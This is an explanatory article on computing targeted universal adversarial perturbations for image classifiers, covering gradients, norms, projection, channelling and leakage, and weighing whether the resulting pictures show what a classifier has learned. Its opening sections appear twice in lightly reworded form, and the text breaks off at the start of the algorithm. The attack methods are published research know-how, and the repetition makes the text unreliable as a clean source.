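# Channelling and projecting adversarial perturbations to show what an image classifier has learned about a class

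## What these pictures are and what they are meant to show

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ostrich" or "school bus". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, computed from the classifier's internals, that makes the classifier return a different label. The perturbation is an array of numbers, one for every colour value of every pixel, so it can also be displayed as a picture. Most perturbations look like television static, but under some restrictions recognisable objects appear in them, such as nails or centipedes.

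Researchers first studied adversarial perturbations as a weakness of neural networks. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) dates the discovery to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too faint for people to see could completely alter a network's answer. Most later work has tried either to fool classifiers more effectively or to protect them. Since 2019, a group at the University of Western Australia has argued for using the same computation to show, in a picture, what a classifier has learned about a class.

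### From pixels to a label

A neural network classifier is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, come from training. It computes a number for each class, called the logit, which is higher when the image counts more strongly towards that class. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

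Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) teach the first step with an image of four pixels and three classes: cat, dog and ship. The same set-up with simpler numbers can show how a perturbation works. Suppose the four pixels have brightness 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and each class has one weight per pixel. The logit for a class is the sum of the brightnesses, each multiplied by its weight. If the weights for "cat" are 2, −1, 1 and 1, its logit is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.2.

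| Class | Weights | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2, −1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 52% | 2.0 | 37% |
| Dog | −1, 2, 3, 1 | 1.8 | 35% | 2.4 | 54% |
| Ship | 1, 1, −2, 1 | 0.8 | 13% | 0.6 | 9% |

The classifier answers "cat". Suppose the target label, the answer someone wants instead, is "dog". The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier's output fits a chosen label. The usual choice, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of that label's probability, so for "dog" it is −log 0.35, or about 1.05. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Here the gradient is (1.82, −1.69, −1.69, 0). The last entry is zero because brightening the fourth pixel raises all three logits equally, which leaves the probabilities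 unchanged.

Training uses a gradient to adjust the weights, while an attack holds the weights fixed and uses a gradient to adjust the input, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. To lower the loss for "dog", the attack moves against the gradient, which here means darkening the first pixel, brightening the second and third, and leaving the fourth alone. With steps of 0.1, the perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1, 0). The right-hand columns of the table give the result, and the classifier now classifies the input as "dog".

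This perturbation is already a crude picture of what the classifier has learned. It is bright where the weights for "dog" exceed those for the other classes and dark where they are lower. The hope behind the method is that something similar holds for a real network, where nobody can interpret the weights directly.

The change of 0.1 in the toy example is fairly large, but the example has only four pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out how the effect grows with the size of the image. If each of *n* inputs changes by ε in the most damaging direction, and the weights have average magnitude *m*, a linear model's output moves by ε*mn*. A typical network input of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 numbers. With an average weight of 0.01, changing every number by one step of the usual 256-step brightness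 scale would move a logit by about 5.9, compared with the gap of 0.4 that separated "cat" from "dog" in the toy example.

The example is a simplification, because real networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues thought they were close enough to linear for this argument to explain why perturbations exist. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this view from a direct test. An image and its perturbed version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network bent more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The gradient at the original image is therefore reliable only near that image, so stronger methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

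### Size, target and number of images

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm (read "l-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation above has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.17. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change a little, whereas an ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change, so a few pixels can change more if the others change less.

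If a step takes the perturbation over the limit, projection replaces it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. Under an ℓ∞ limit, projection cuts every excessive value back to the limit. Under an ℓ2 limit, it shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion, so with a limit of 0.1 the example would become roughly (−0.058, +0.058, +0.058, 0).

A perturbation is targeted if it pushes images towards one chosen label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. It can be designed for one image or for many. A universal perturbation is a single array that changes the label of most images it is added to. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported the first in 2017, and theirs were untargeted. A perturbation can also be designed to relabel only images of one source class, for example changing the label "ostrich" to "zebra" without changing the labels of lion images. Its success rate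 is the percentage of perturbed source images that receive the target label, and its leakage is the percentage of perturbed images from other classes that also receive it.

### The puzzle

Adversarial perturbations change the classifier's label, but random changes of the same size seldom do, as Mądry and colleagues point out. The pattern of a perturbation must therefore carry information about the classifier, though oddly it usually looks like noise to people.

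These pictures can show what a classifier has learned about a class if the classifier is robust. A standard classifier is trained on ordinary labelled images, while a robust one is trained on perturbed images. Each step of robust training finds the small perturbation that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of classifier on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The standard classifiers' gradients looked very noisy, while the robust classifiers' gradients followed edges and other features that matter to human viewers.

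Tsipras and colleagues then followed the gradients much further than an attacker normally would. On the ImageNet photographs, they allowed an ℓ2 change forty times as large as the one used in robust training. The result still looked like a noisy copy of the original photograph when the classifier was a standard one, but could often pass for a picture of a different class when the classifier was robust.

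Yet with plenty of training data, the standard classifiers in this study were more accurate on unaltered images than the robust ones, and a classifier that recognises dogs reliably has presumably learned something about dogs. Several researchers explain the contrast by saying that standard classifiers rely on patterns people cannot see. The Western Australian group set out to show instead that the usual perturbation is a poor way of displaying what these classifiers have learned.

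### Three papers from Western Australia

The first paper, *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2019), was about fooling classifiers. It computed single perturbations, each designed to relabel a whole source class, and included a term to limit leakage to other classes. The attack was tested on ten pairs of classes for each of four ImageNet classifiers. With no pixel value allowed to change by more than 15 on a 0–255 scale, average success rates on fresh images ranged from 71% to 86%. Leakage was between 24% and 37%, which is high for an attack meant to affect only one class. On a face-recognition network, leakage was about 2%.

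In a side experiment, the group removed the size limit and let the computation run until the classifier gave every test image of the source class the target label. Characteristic features of the target class then appeared, repeated across the perturbation. Different runs for the same pair of classes gave different pictures with the same features. The effect was clearest in VGG-16, a relatively simple network, and harder to see in more complex ones.

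A year later, the picture itself was the aim of *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, which Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues presented at the 2020 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). They argued that a perturbation computed for one image mostly reflects the peculiarities of that image. Untargeted universal perturbations show more regular patterns because they have to work on many images, but they push those images towards many different labels, so there is no reason to expect any one class to appear. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues therefore made a single perturbation push many unrelated images to the same label.

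Jalwana and colleagues drew 256 photographs at random from ImageNet, excluding the target class, and gave extra weight to one seed image so that a different seed would yield a different picture. They adjusted the perturbation until the classifier gave the target label an average probability of at least 80%. The best feature of this design is that it uses no photographs of the target class, so any nail in the picture for "nail" has to come from the classifier.

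Two further operations shape the result. One is projection, the step described above, here with an ℓ2 limit. Attackers use it to keep a perturbation invisible. Jalwana and colleagues instead repeatedly add to the perturbation and shrink it back because they expect this to make the patterns that most strongly push the classifier towards the target label grow relative to everything else.

Channelling, which the group also calls refinement, concentrates the perturbation in certain places. It feeds the perturbation itself to the classifier as though it were a photograph, finds the regions that activate the deeper layers, strengthens the perturbation there and erases it elsewhere. The computation then resumes, with another round of channelling every 50 steps. The group describes the method as faithful to the classifier because it uses no outside model of what natural images look like.

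The third paper, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021), joins the two lines of work by treating fooling and explaining as one optimisation problem under different constraints. The fooling version keeps the source class and the term that discourages leakage, because an attacker wants to control which images change label. The explaining version may push every image to the target class, since the original labels hardly matter for explanation.

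### Four questions to ask of a picture

The 2021 paper claims that the pictures explain a classifier by letting a person work out what an unlabelled output of an unknown classifier stands for, and by showing which geometric patterns the classifier uses as the distinguishing features of a class. The second claim is much stronger, and a striking picture is not enough to support it.

To test whether people can recognise the class in these pictures, one could show the pictures without labels and ask viewers to name the class. The two explanation papers do not report such a test. They print selected examples with the target label beside each, and it is easier to find a centipede in a tangle of lines after reading the word "centipede". I expect people would recognise many of the classes without labels, but we can't tell how often from selected, labelled examples.

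## What these pictures are and what they are meant to show

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ostrich" or "school bus". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, computed from the classifier's internals, that makes the classifier return a different label. The perturbation is an array with one number for every colour value of every pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. Most perturbations look like television static, but when they are restricted in certain ways, recognisable objects such as nails or centipedes appear in them.

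*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) dates the discovery of adversarial perturbations to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to an image too faint for people to see could completely alter a neural network's answer. Most later work has tried either to fool classifiers more effectively or to protect them. Since 2019, a group at the University of Western Australia has argued for using the same computation to show in a picture what a classifier has learned about a class.

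### From pixels to a label

A neural network classifier applies a long series of arithmetic operations to an image, using constants, called weights, that are set by training. It produces one number for each class, called a logit, which is higher the more strongly the image counts towards that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

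Lecturers at Stanford (2025) introduce the first step with a four-pixel image and three classes: cat, dog and ship. The same set-up with simpler numbers shows how a perturbation works. Here the pixels have brightness 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and each class has one weight per pixel. To get a class's logit, we multiply each pixel's brightness by its weight and add the results. For "cat" the logit is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.2.

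| Class | Weights | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2, −1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 52% | 2.0 | 37% |
| Dog | −1, 2, 3, 1 | 1.8 | 35% | 2.4 | 54% |
| Ship | 1, 1, −2, 1 | 0.8 | 13% | 0.6 | 9% |

The classifier labels the image "cat". Suppose someone wants it to choose "dog" instead, so "dog" is the target label. The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier's output fits a chosen label. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that label's probability, or about 1.05 for "dog". The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels has one entry per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. In this example the gradient is (1.82, −1.69, −1.69, 0). The last entry is zero because brightening the fourth pixel raises all three logits equally, which leaves the class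 probabilities unchanged.

Training uses a gradient to adjust the weights, while an attack holds the weights fixed and uses a gradient to adjust the input (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes, 2018). To lower the loss for "dog", the attack moves against the gradient by darkening the first pixel, brightening the second and third, and leaving the fourth unchanged. With steps of 0.1, the perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1, 0). The right-hand columns of the table show the resulting image, which the classifier now labels "dog".

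This perturbation is already a crude picture of what the classifier has learned. It is bright where the weights for "dog" exceed those for the other classes and dark where they fall short. The method is based on the hope that something similar holds for a real network, where nobody can tell what it has learned just by reading the weights.

A change of 0.1 is not small, but the toy example has only four pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how the effect grows with the size of the image. If each of *n* inputs changes by ε in the most damaging direction, and the weights have average magnitude *m*, a linear model's output moves by ε*mn*. A typical network input has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. If the average magnitude of the weights is 0.01, changing every number in this way by one step of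 the usual 256-step brightness scale would move a logit by about 5.9, compared with the gap of 0.4 that separated "cat" from "dog" in the toy example.

The example is a simplification, because real networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues thought they were close enough to linear for this argument to explain why adversarial perturbations exist. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this view from a direct test. An image and its perturbed version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The gradient at the original image is therefore reliable only near that image. Stronger methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

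### Size, target and number of images

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm (read "l-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the perturbation above, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.1 and the ℓ2 norm is about 0.17. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change a little, whereas an ℓ2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest barely change.

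If a step takes the perturbation over the limit, projection replaces it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. Under an ℓ∞ limit, projection cuts every excessive value back to the limit. Under an ℓ2 limit, it shrinks all the values by the same factor. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, the example would become roughly (−0.058, +0.058, +0.058, 0).

A perturbation is targeted if it pushes images towards one chosen label, and untargeted if it only needs to produce a wrong label. It can be made for one image or for many. A universal perturbation is a single array that changes the label of most images it is added to. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported the first in 2017, and theirs were untargeted. A perturbation can also be made to relabel only the images of one source class, for example changing the label of ostrich images to zebra but not the label of lion images. Its success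 rate is the share of perturbed source images that receive the target label, and its leakage is the share of perturbed images from other classes that also receive it.

### The puzzle

Mądry and colleagues point out that random changes of the same size as an adversarial perturbation seldom alter the label. So the perturbation must carry information about the classifier, though to people it usually looks like noise.

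A standard classifier learns from ordinary labelled images, while a robust classifier learns from perturbed ones. At every step of robust training, a procedure finds the small perturbation that it estimates will raise the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the gradients of the two kinds of classifier on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The standard classifiers' gradients looked very noisy, while the robust classifiers' gradients followed edges and other features that matter to human viewers.

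Tsipras and colleagues then used the gradients to make much larger changes than an attacker normally would. On the ImageNet photographs, they allowed an ℓ2 change forty times as large as the one used in robust training. With a robust classifier, the result could often pass for a picture of a different class, while with a standard classifier it still looked like a noisy copy of the original photograph.

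Yet standard classifiers are accurate, and with plenty of training data the ones in this study were more accurate on unaltered images than the robust ones. A classifier that recognises dogs reliably has presumably learned something about dogs. Either it relies on patterns that people cannot see, which is how several researchers interpret the contrast between standard and robust classifiers, or the usual perturbation is a poor way to show what it has learned. The Western Australian group set out to show that the second explanation is correct.

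### Three papers from Western Australia

The first paper, *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (2019), was about fooling classifiers. In it, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues computed single perturbations to relabel a whole source class, with a term to limit leakage to other classes. They tested ten pairs of classes on each of four ImageNet classifiers, changing no value by more than 15 on the scale from 0 to 255. Average success rates on fresh images ranged from 71% to 86%. Leakage was between 24% and 37%, which is high for an attack meant to affect only one class. On a face-recognition network, leakage was about 2%.

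In a side experiment, the group removed the limit on the perturbation's size and let the computation run until every test image of the source class received the target label. Characteristic features of the target class then appeared, repeated across the perturbation. Different runs for the same pair of classes gave different pictures with the same features. The effect was clearest in VGG-16, a relatively simple network, and harder to see in more complex ones.

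A year later, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues made the picture itself the aim in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, presented at the 2020 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). They argued that a perturbation computed for one image mostly reflects the peculiarities of that image. Untargeted universal perturbations show more regular patterns because they have to work on many images, but they push those images towards many different labels, so there is no reason for any one class to appear in the pattern. The researchers therefore made a single perturbation push many unrelated images to the same label.

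Jalwana and colleagues drew 256 random photographs from ImageNet, excluding the target class, and gave extra weight to one seed image, so a different seed would yield a different picture. They adjusted the perturbation until the classifier gave the target label an average probability of at least 80%. The best feature of this design is that no photograph labelled "nail" goes into the computation, so the nails in the resulting picture must come from the classifier, unless a nail happens to appear in a photograph of something else.

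The projection step described above uses an ℓ2 limit here. Attackers use projection to keep a perturbation invisible. Jalwana and colleagues use it because they expect that repeatedly adding to the perturbation and shrinking it back will make the patterns that most strongly drive the target label grow relative to all others.

Channelling, which the researchers also call refinement, concentrates the perturbation in the regions that activate the classifier's deeper layers. To find these regions, they feed the perturbation to the classifier as though it were a photograph. They then strengthen the perturbation there, erase it elsewhere and resume the computation, repeating the channelling every 50 steps. No step uses an outside model of what natural images look like, which is why they describe the method as faithful to the classifier.

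The third paper, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021), joins the two lines of work by treating fooling and explaining as one optimisation problem under different constraints. The fooling version keeps the source class and the term against leakage because an attacker wants to control which images change label. In the explaining version the original labels hardly matter, so the perturbation may push every image to the target class.

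### Four questions to ask of a picture

In the 2021 paper, Akhtar and colleagues claim that the pictures explain a classifier in two ways: they let a person work out what an unlabelled output of an unknown classifier stands for, and they show which geometric patterns the classifier treats as the distinguishing features of a class. The second claim is much stronger, and a striking picture is not enough to support it.

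One could find out whether people can recognise the class in these pictures by showing the pictures without labels and asking viewers to name the class. Neither of the two explanation papers reports such a test. Both print selected examples with the target label beside each, and a viewer who has just read the word "centipede" can more easily find one in a tangle of lines.

The success rate measures how often the perturbation makes the classifier predict the label, and it can be high even when nobody recognises anything in the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a very simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For such a model, the most damaging perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit is exactly the sign of each weight times the limit. At a size of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this perturbation raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet a person would not readily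 connect it with 3s or 7s. The success rate also measures the effect of the whole array, including any faint noise around the visible shape, so we can't tell from a high rate whether the nail in the picture caused the prediction.

A picture computed for one class might favour a whole family of related classes. Leakage does not measure this, because it concerns which images change label rather than what label they change to. Akhtar and colleagues saw something similar in the 2019 experiments, when they turned one kind of vehicle into another and recorded the most common wrong label along the way. These labels were mostly other means of transport, so an unfinished perturbation for one vehicle can favour a different one. A fair test would compute pictures for closely related classes, such as two breeds of dog, and check that each picture raises the score of its own label more than the other's.

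These pictures alone don't show whether the classifier uses the same pattern on real photographs. The computation searches for anything that raises the target's probability, so it may repeat a feature a dozen times, with no background and in arrangements that no camera would record. A classifier could respond strongly to such an array and still recognize actual school buses mainly by the yellow paint or the road underneath. Finding out requires tests on photographs of the class, such as removing the pattern and measuring how far the logit falls.

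## Choosing the images and the target label

What a perturbation shows depends first on which images it has to relabel and which label they have to receive.

### One image

Akhtar and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that a perturbation computed for one image shows little about the classifier in general, because it can exploit whatever that image happens to contain. To make a classifier label a photograph of a cat "sea lion", for example, the perturbation might blur the edge of an ear or darken a patch of carpet that already raises the "sea lion" logit slightly. Neither change would help with a photograph of a lorry.

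Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, found a way to measure how much the image and the perturbation each contribute. They gave a network the image alone, the perturbation alone, and the two added together, and recorded the logits of all the classes each time. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the logits for the sum and the logits for each part. For two lists of logits *x* and *y* with averages x̄ and ȳ, the correlation is

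*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)(*y*ᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − ȳ)²]

It is 1 when the two lists rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls. An invented example with four classes shows how it works:

| Class | Image alone | Perturbation alone | Image plus perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 1 |
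| Sea lion | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Ship | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Correlation with last column | 0.44 | 0.88 | |

Here the perturbation accounts for more of the network's response than the image does.

Two control experiments suggest that the measure works. In the first, Zhang and colleagues added 1,000 random pairs of photographs and classified the sums with VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. In 445 cases the sum received the same label as one of its two photographs, and in 96% of those it was the photograph with the higher correlation. The correlations averaged 0.74 for the stronger photograph and 0.27 for the weaker. In the other 555 cases the sum received a third label, and the averages were closer, at 0.63 and 0.33. In the second control, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) to a photograph. The photograph's correlation with the sum stayed at 0.91,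 and the noise's was low.

A perturbation made for one image behaved much like the random noise. The logits for the perturbation alone correlated only weakly with those for the perturbed image, and the original image remained the stronger influence, yet the classifier changed its answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with its image. That would explain why nobody recognises anything in the perturbation when it is displayed without the photograph, which supplies part of the pattern. They acknowledge that this part of the analysis violates the method's assumption of two independent inputs, because a perturbation computed from an image depends on that image.

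### Many images, any wrong label

When one perturbation has to work on many photographs, changes that suit only one of them mostly cancel out in the average gradient. For example, a change that helps on a photograph of a cat but hurts on one of a lorry adds little. Changes that help on nearly every photograph accumulate.

Even so, untargeted universal perturbations seldom contain recognisable objects. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to the variety of labels these perturbations produce. But *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) and the survey *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) both note that untargeted universal perturbations generally push most images towards one common label. If so, varied labels cannot be the main reason the objects are missing.

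A simpler argument for naming a target is that it lets the researcher choose the class. To learn what a classifier has learned about nails, for example, they need a perturbation that pushes images towards "nail". Naming a target also seems to strengthen the pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' test, an untargeted universal perturbation outweighed the image, but by less than a targeted one did.

Restricting the images without choosing a target label doesn't make the perturbation readable either. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) computed perturbations that make a network give any wrong label to images from a few chosen classes, while disturbing the other classes as little as possible. The perturbations looked like random noise on VGG networks and had some pattern on ResNets, another common family of networks, but not one that people could interpret.

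### Many images, one target label

Let *C*(*I*) be the label the classifier gives to image *I*, *t* the target label and *p* the perturbation. Akhtar and colleagues look for a *p* that satisfies

P[*C*(*I* + *p*) = *t*] ≥ γ, with ‖*p*‖ ≤ η

where the images come from a large set, γ is the success rate to reach and η is the size limit. The next section explains how the computation finds such a *p*.

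By Zhang and colleagues' measure, targeted universal perturbations give the reverse of the single-image result. The logits for the sum of image and perturbation correlated more strongly with the perturbation's logits than with the image's, and the correlation with the image's was close to zero. They summarize this by saying that the perturbation contains the features and the image behaves like noise. The main demonstration uses one photograph, one network and the target "sea lion", with further cases in a supplement.

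If the images behave like noise, the choice of images should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing ImageNet's training photographs with pictures from other collections, and found only a marginal difference in results. On VGG16, the average success rate over eight target labels was 75% with the photographs of everyday objects in Pascal VOC and 73% with the scenes in Places365. Weng and colleagues got a similar result with another collection, COCO. Using the ordinary cross-entropy loss on three networks, they reached an average success rate of 77% with ImageNet photographs and 75% with COCO.

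The comparison with noise has limits, though. When Zhang and colleagues used plain white images or random noise as the base set, the perturbations worked less well. Presumably a perturbation can override real objects and textures only if images containing them were used to compute it.

The photographs can also affect where features appear in a perturbation. In Weng and colleagues' perturbations for "goose", the fine patterns associated with the target lay mostly near the borders. They think this is because the main object in a photograph usually sits in the middle. So a feature's position may reflect how people frame photographs more than what the classifier has learned.

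The features seem to come mainly from the network. Weng and colleagues gave several "goose" perturbations to a separate network and correlated the resulting logits. The correlations were about 0.9 between perturbations made for the same network with different loss functions, and much lower between perturbations made for different networks.

### How many images

Park and colleagues call the images used to compute a universal perturbation the base set, and its size *K*. When *K* is 1, the result is an ordinary single-image perturbation. They used a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish ten broad groups, such as birds, trucks and fungi, each made from six ImageNet classes. They computed and displayed perturbations for "bird" using base sets of different sizes. The pictures improved as the base set grew, but recognisable patterns became obvious only from about 64 images. The signal that a newly trained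 classifier could learn from had already fallen sharply at 16.

These pictures involved no channelling or other post-processing, so on this network a large enough base set and a target label were sufficient to produce recognisable shapes. The figure of 64 is only a rough guide, because Park and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and the comparison covers one target label. A network with a thousand narrow classes may also need more images than one with ten broad ones. The explanation method of Jalwana and colleagues uses 256, which leaves a reasonable margin.

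The success rate is a poor guide to how many images to use. Weng and colleagues varied the size of the base set for the target "grey owl" on a ResNet-50 and found that it made little difference to the success rate, which was high even with 100 photographs. Someone who stopped adding images once the success rate levelled off could easily stop before the picture was as clear as it could get.

### One source class, with the others protected

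Akhtar and colleagues' fooling version, which relabels one source class and limits leakage to the others, adds three conditions to the objective:

- The target label differs from the true label of the source images.
- The images *I* in the objective come only from the source class.
- For images from all other classes, P[*C*(*I* + *p*) = *t*] < γ.

The third condition is surprisingly weak. The experiments set γ at 80%, so a perturbation that gave the target label to 79% of all other images would still satisfy it. The computation itself is stricter. Half the images at each step come from the source class and half from other classes, and the perturbation changes so as to reduce

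E_source[*J*(*I* + *p*, *t*)] + δ · E_other[*J*(*I* + *p*, ℓ)]

where E is an average, *J* is the cross-entropy loss and ℓ is an image's true label. The first term pushes source images towards the target. The second rewards the perturbation for leaving the other images correctly classified. The factor δ rescales the second term so that neither group dominates merely because its gradients are longer.

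The second term is necessary because a perturbation computed only on the chosen classes also affects the others. Zhang and colleagues showed this in *CD-UAP* with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They computed an untargeted perturbation using images from only five classes. Accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on those classes, but also by 54 points on the other 95. When they drew half of each batch from the other classes and used a loss that protected them, accuracy fell by 49 points on the chosen classes and 17 points on the others.

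Leakage remained high in Akhtar and colleagues' experiments despite the protection. They tested an ℓ2 limit of 4,500 as well as the ℓ∞ limit of 15. The ℓ2 limit is equivalent to changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by about 12. The table gives averages over ten source–target pairs for the ImageNet networks and five for a face-recognition network.

| Network | Success, ℓ∞ | Leakage, ℓ∞ | Success, ℓ2 | Leakage, ℓ2 |
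|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 81% | 30% | 87% | 30% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 31% | 90% | 38% |
| Inception-V3 | 71% | 24% | 71% | 46% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 86% | 37% | 90% | 56% |
| Face network | 82% | 2% | 79% | 2% |

In the Inception-V3 row, changing the type of size limit left the success rate at 71% but nearly doubled the leakage, so a success rate should be reported with a leakage figure.

When Akhtar and colleagues removed the protective term in the appendix to their 2019 paper, leakage on the ImageNet networks rose by between 18.5% and 63.6%, while average success rates changed by about 5% at most. They don't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. Without the term, leakage of 30% on VGG-16 would rise to about 48% if they are percentage points, or about 35% if they are relative changes.

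Perturbations of this kind give the target label to between a quarter and more than half of the images from other classes. A classifier almost never labels an ordinary photograph of a teapot or a bridge "zebra", so much of what a perturbation that turns ostriches into zebras contains must be evidence for "zebra" that works on almost any image. Leakage this high rules out reading the perturbation as a display of what the classifier uses to tell the two classes apart, and it is a serious problem for any claim that the pattern belongs to one source–target pair. It is no problem for someone who only wants to see what the classifier has learned about zebras, and may even help.

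The source class has some influence. On VGG-16, source images received the target label more than two and a half times as often as other images. Different source classes also needed perturbations of very different sizes. When Akhtar and colleagues removed the size limit and required 95% success on MobileNet-V2, changing the label from airship to space shuttle took a perturbation with an average ℓ2 norm of about 3,600, compared with about 7,400 for school bus to space shuttle. They also report that the target's features were more pronounced when the source class looked less like the target. A source class that already resembles the target may need only a few of the target's features added.

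The claim that a pattern is specific to its pair is far more plausible on the face network, where leakage is about 2%. Akhtar and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that leakage is low there because a face fills most of its photograph, leaving little irrelevant background to influence the perturbation. They did not test this, but one could crop ImageNet photographs tightly around their objects and see whether leakage falls.

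### A mixed set with a seed image

The explanation method has only one condition, which is that the images consist of random photographs plus the seed image *d*:

*I* ∈ {random photographs} ∪ {*d*}

In the code, according to Akhtar and colleagues' 2021 paper, the seed takes the place of the source class and the other 255 photographs take the place of the protected classes, except that they too now have to receive the target label. The computation therefore reduces something like

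*J*(*d* + *p*, *t*) + δ · E_others[*J*(*I* + *p*, *t*)]

If δ works as it does in the source-class version, the seed has about as much influence as the other 255 photographs combined. This brings back some of the dependence on a single image that the larger set was meant to remove. In return, different seeds give different pictures. Akhtar and colleagues print two pictures from different seeds for each target class, and argue that because both show recognisable features, the network must have learned the class in a general way.

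That interpretation is reasonable, but varied pictures alone don't establish it. Some of the variety may come from outlines in the seed photograph, and some from chance. Repeated runs in the 2019 experiments produced different pictures even without a seed, because each run drew its images in a different random order. To find out what the seed contributes, one would have to compare pictures made with different seeds to pictures from repeated runs with the same seed.

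### Choosing in practice

For a classifier with many classes, 256 varied photographs is a sensible starting point, and they need not come from the classifier's own training data. One way to check whether the set is large enough is to compute the perturbation twice, using two sets with no photographs in common. If the two perturbations share no features, the set is too small. Another check is to give the classifier the perturbation alone. If the target's logit is not among the highest, the perturbation still depends on the images it was made for. A much lower success rate on new photographs than on the base set is another sign of this dependence.

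The base set should exclude photographs of the target class. The classifier already gives them the target label, so they raise the success rate without any help from the perturbation, and a critic could object that the object in the picture came from them. A random sample of 256 photographs from 1,000 equally common classes has roughly a one-in-four chance of including at least one from the target class. With ten classes, it would include about 26. Park and colleagues' objective averages over all ten of their classes, so their evidence that a bird pattern comes purely from the network is weaker than Akhtar and colleagues' would be. Running the classifier on the base set before adding any perturbation can catch mistakes, since hardly any images should receive the target label. If the picture shows only a faint detail of the target, the base set may contain too many look-alikes, such as other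 breeds of dog when the target is a beagle.

Each target needs several seeds, and features that appear with all of them should count for more. A second test keeps one seed and changes the target. A shape that stays the same, such as a curve that appears in the pictures for "nail" and "centipede", probably comes from the seed photograph, and the seed should have less weight. If changing the seed alters the picture no more than repeating the run does, the seed is having no effect and needs more weight.

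## Computing the perturbation and projecting it to a fixed size

Once the images and the target label are chosen, a loop computes the perturbation. Each pass finds which pixel changes would raise the target's probability on a few images, adds those changes to the perturbation, and shrinks the perturbation if it has grown too large. Attackers had used similar loops for years. Jalwana and colleagues added a seed image and a check on the direction of each step, and they used the shrinking for a new purpose.

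### One pass through the loop

The perturbation starts at zero everywhere. Jalwana and colleagues then repeat these steps:

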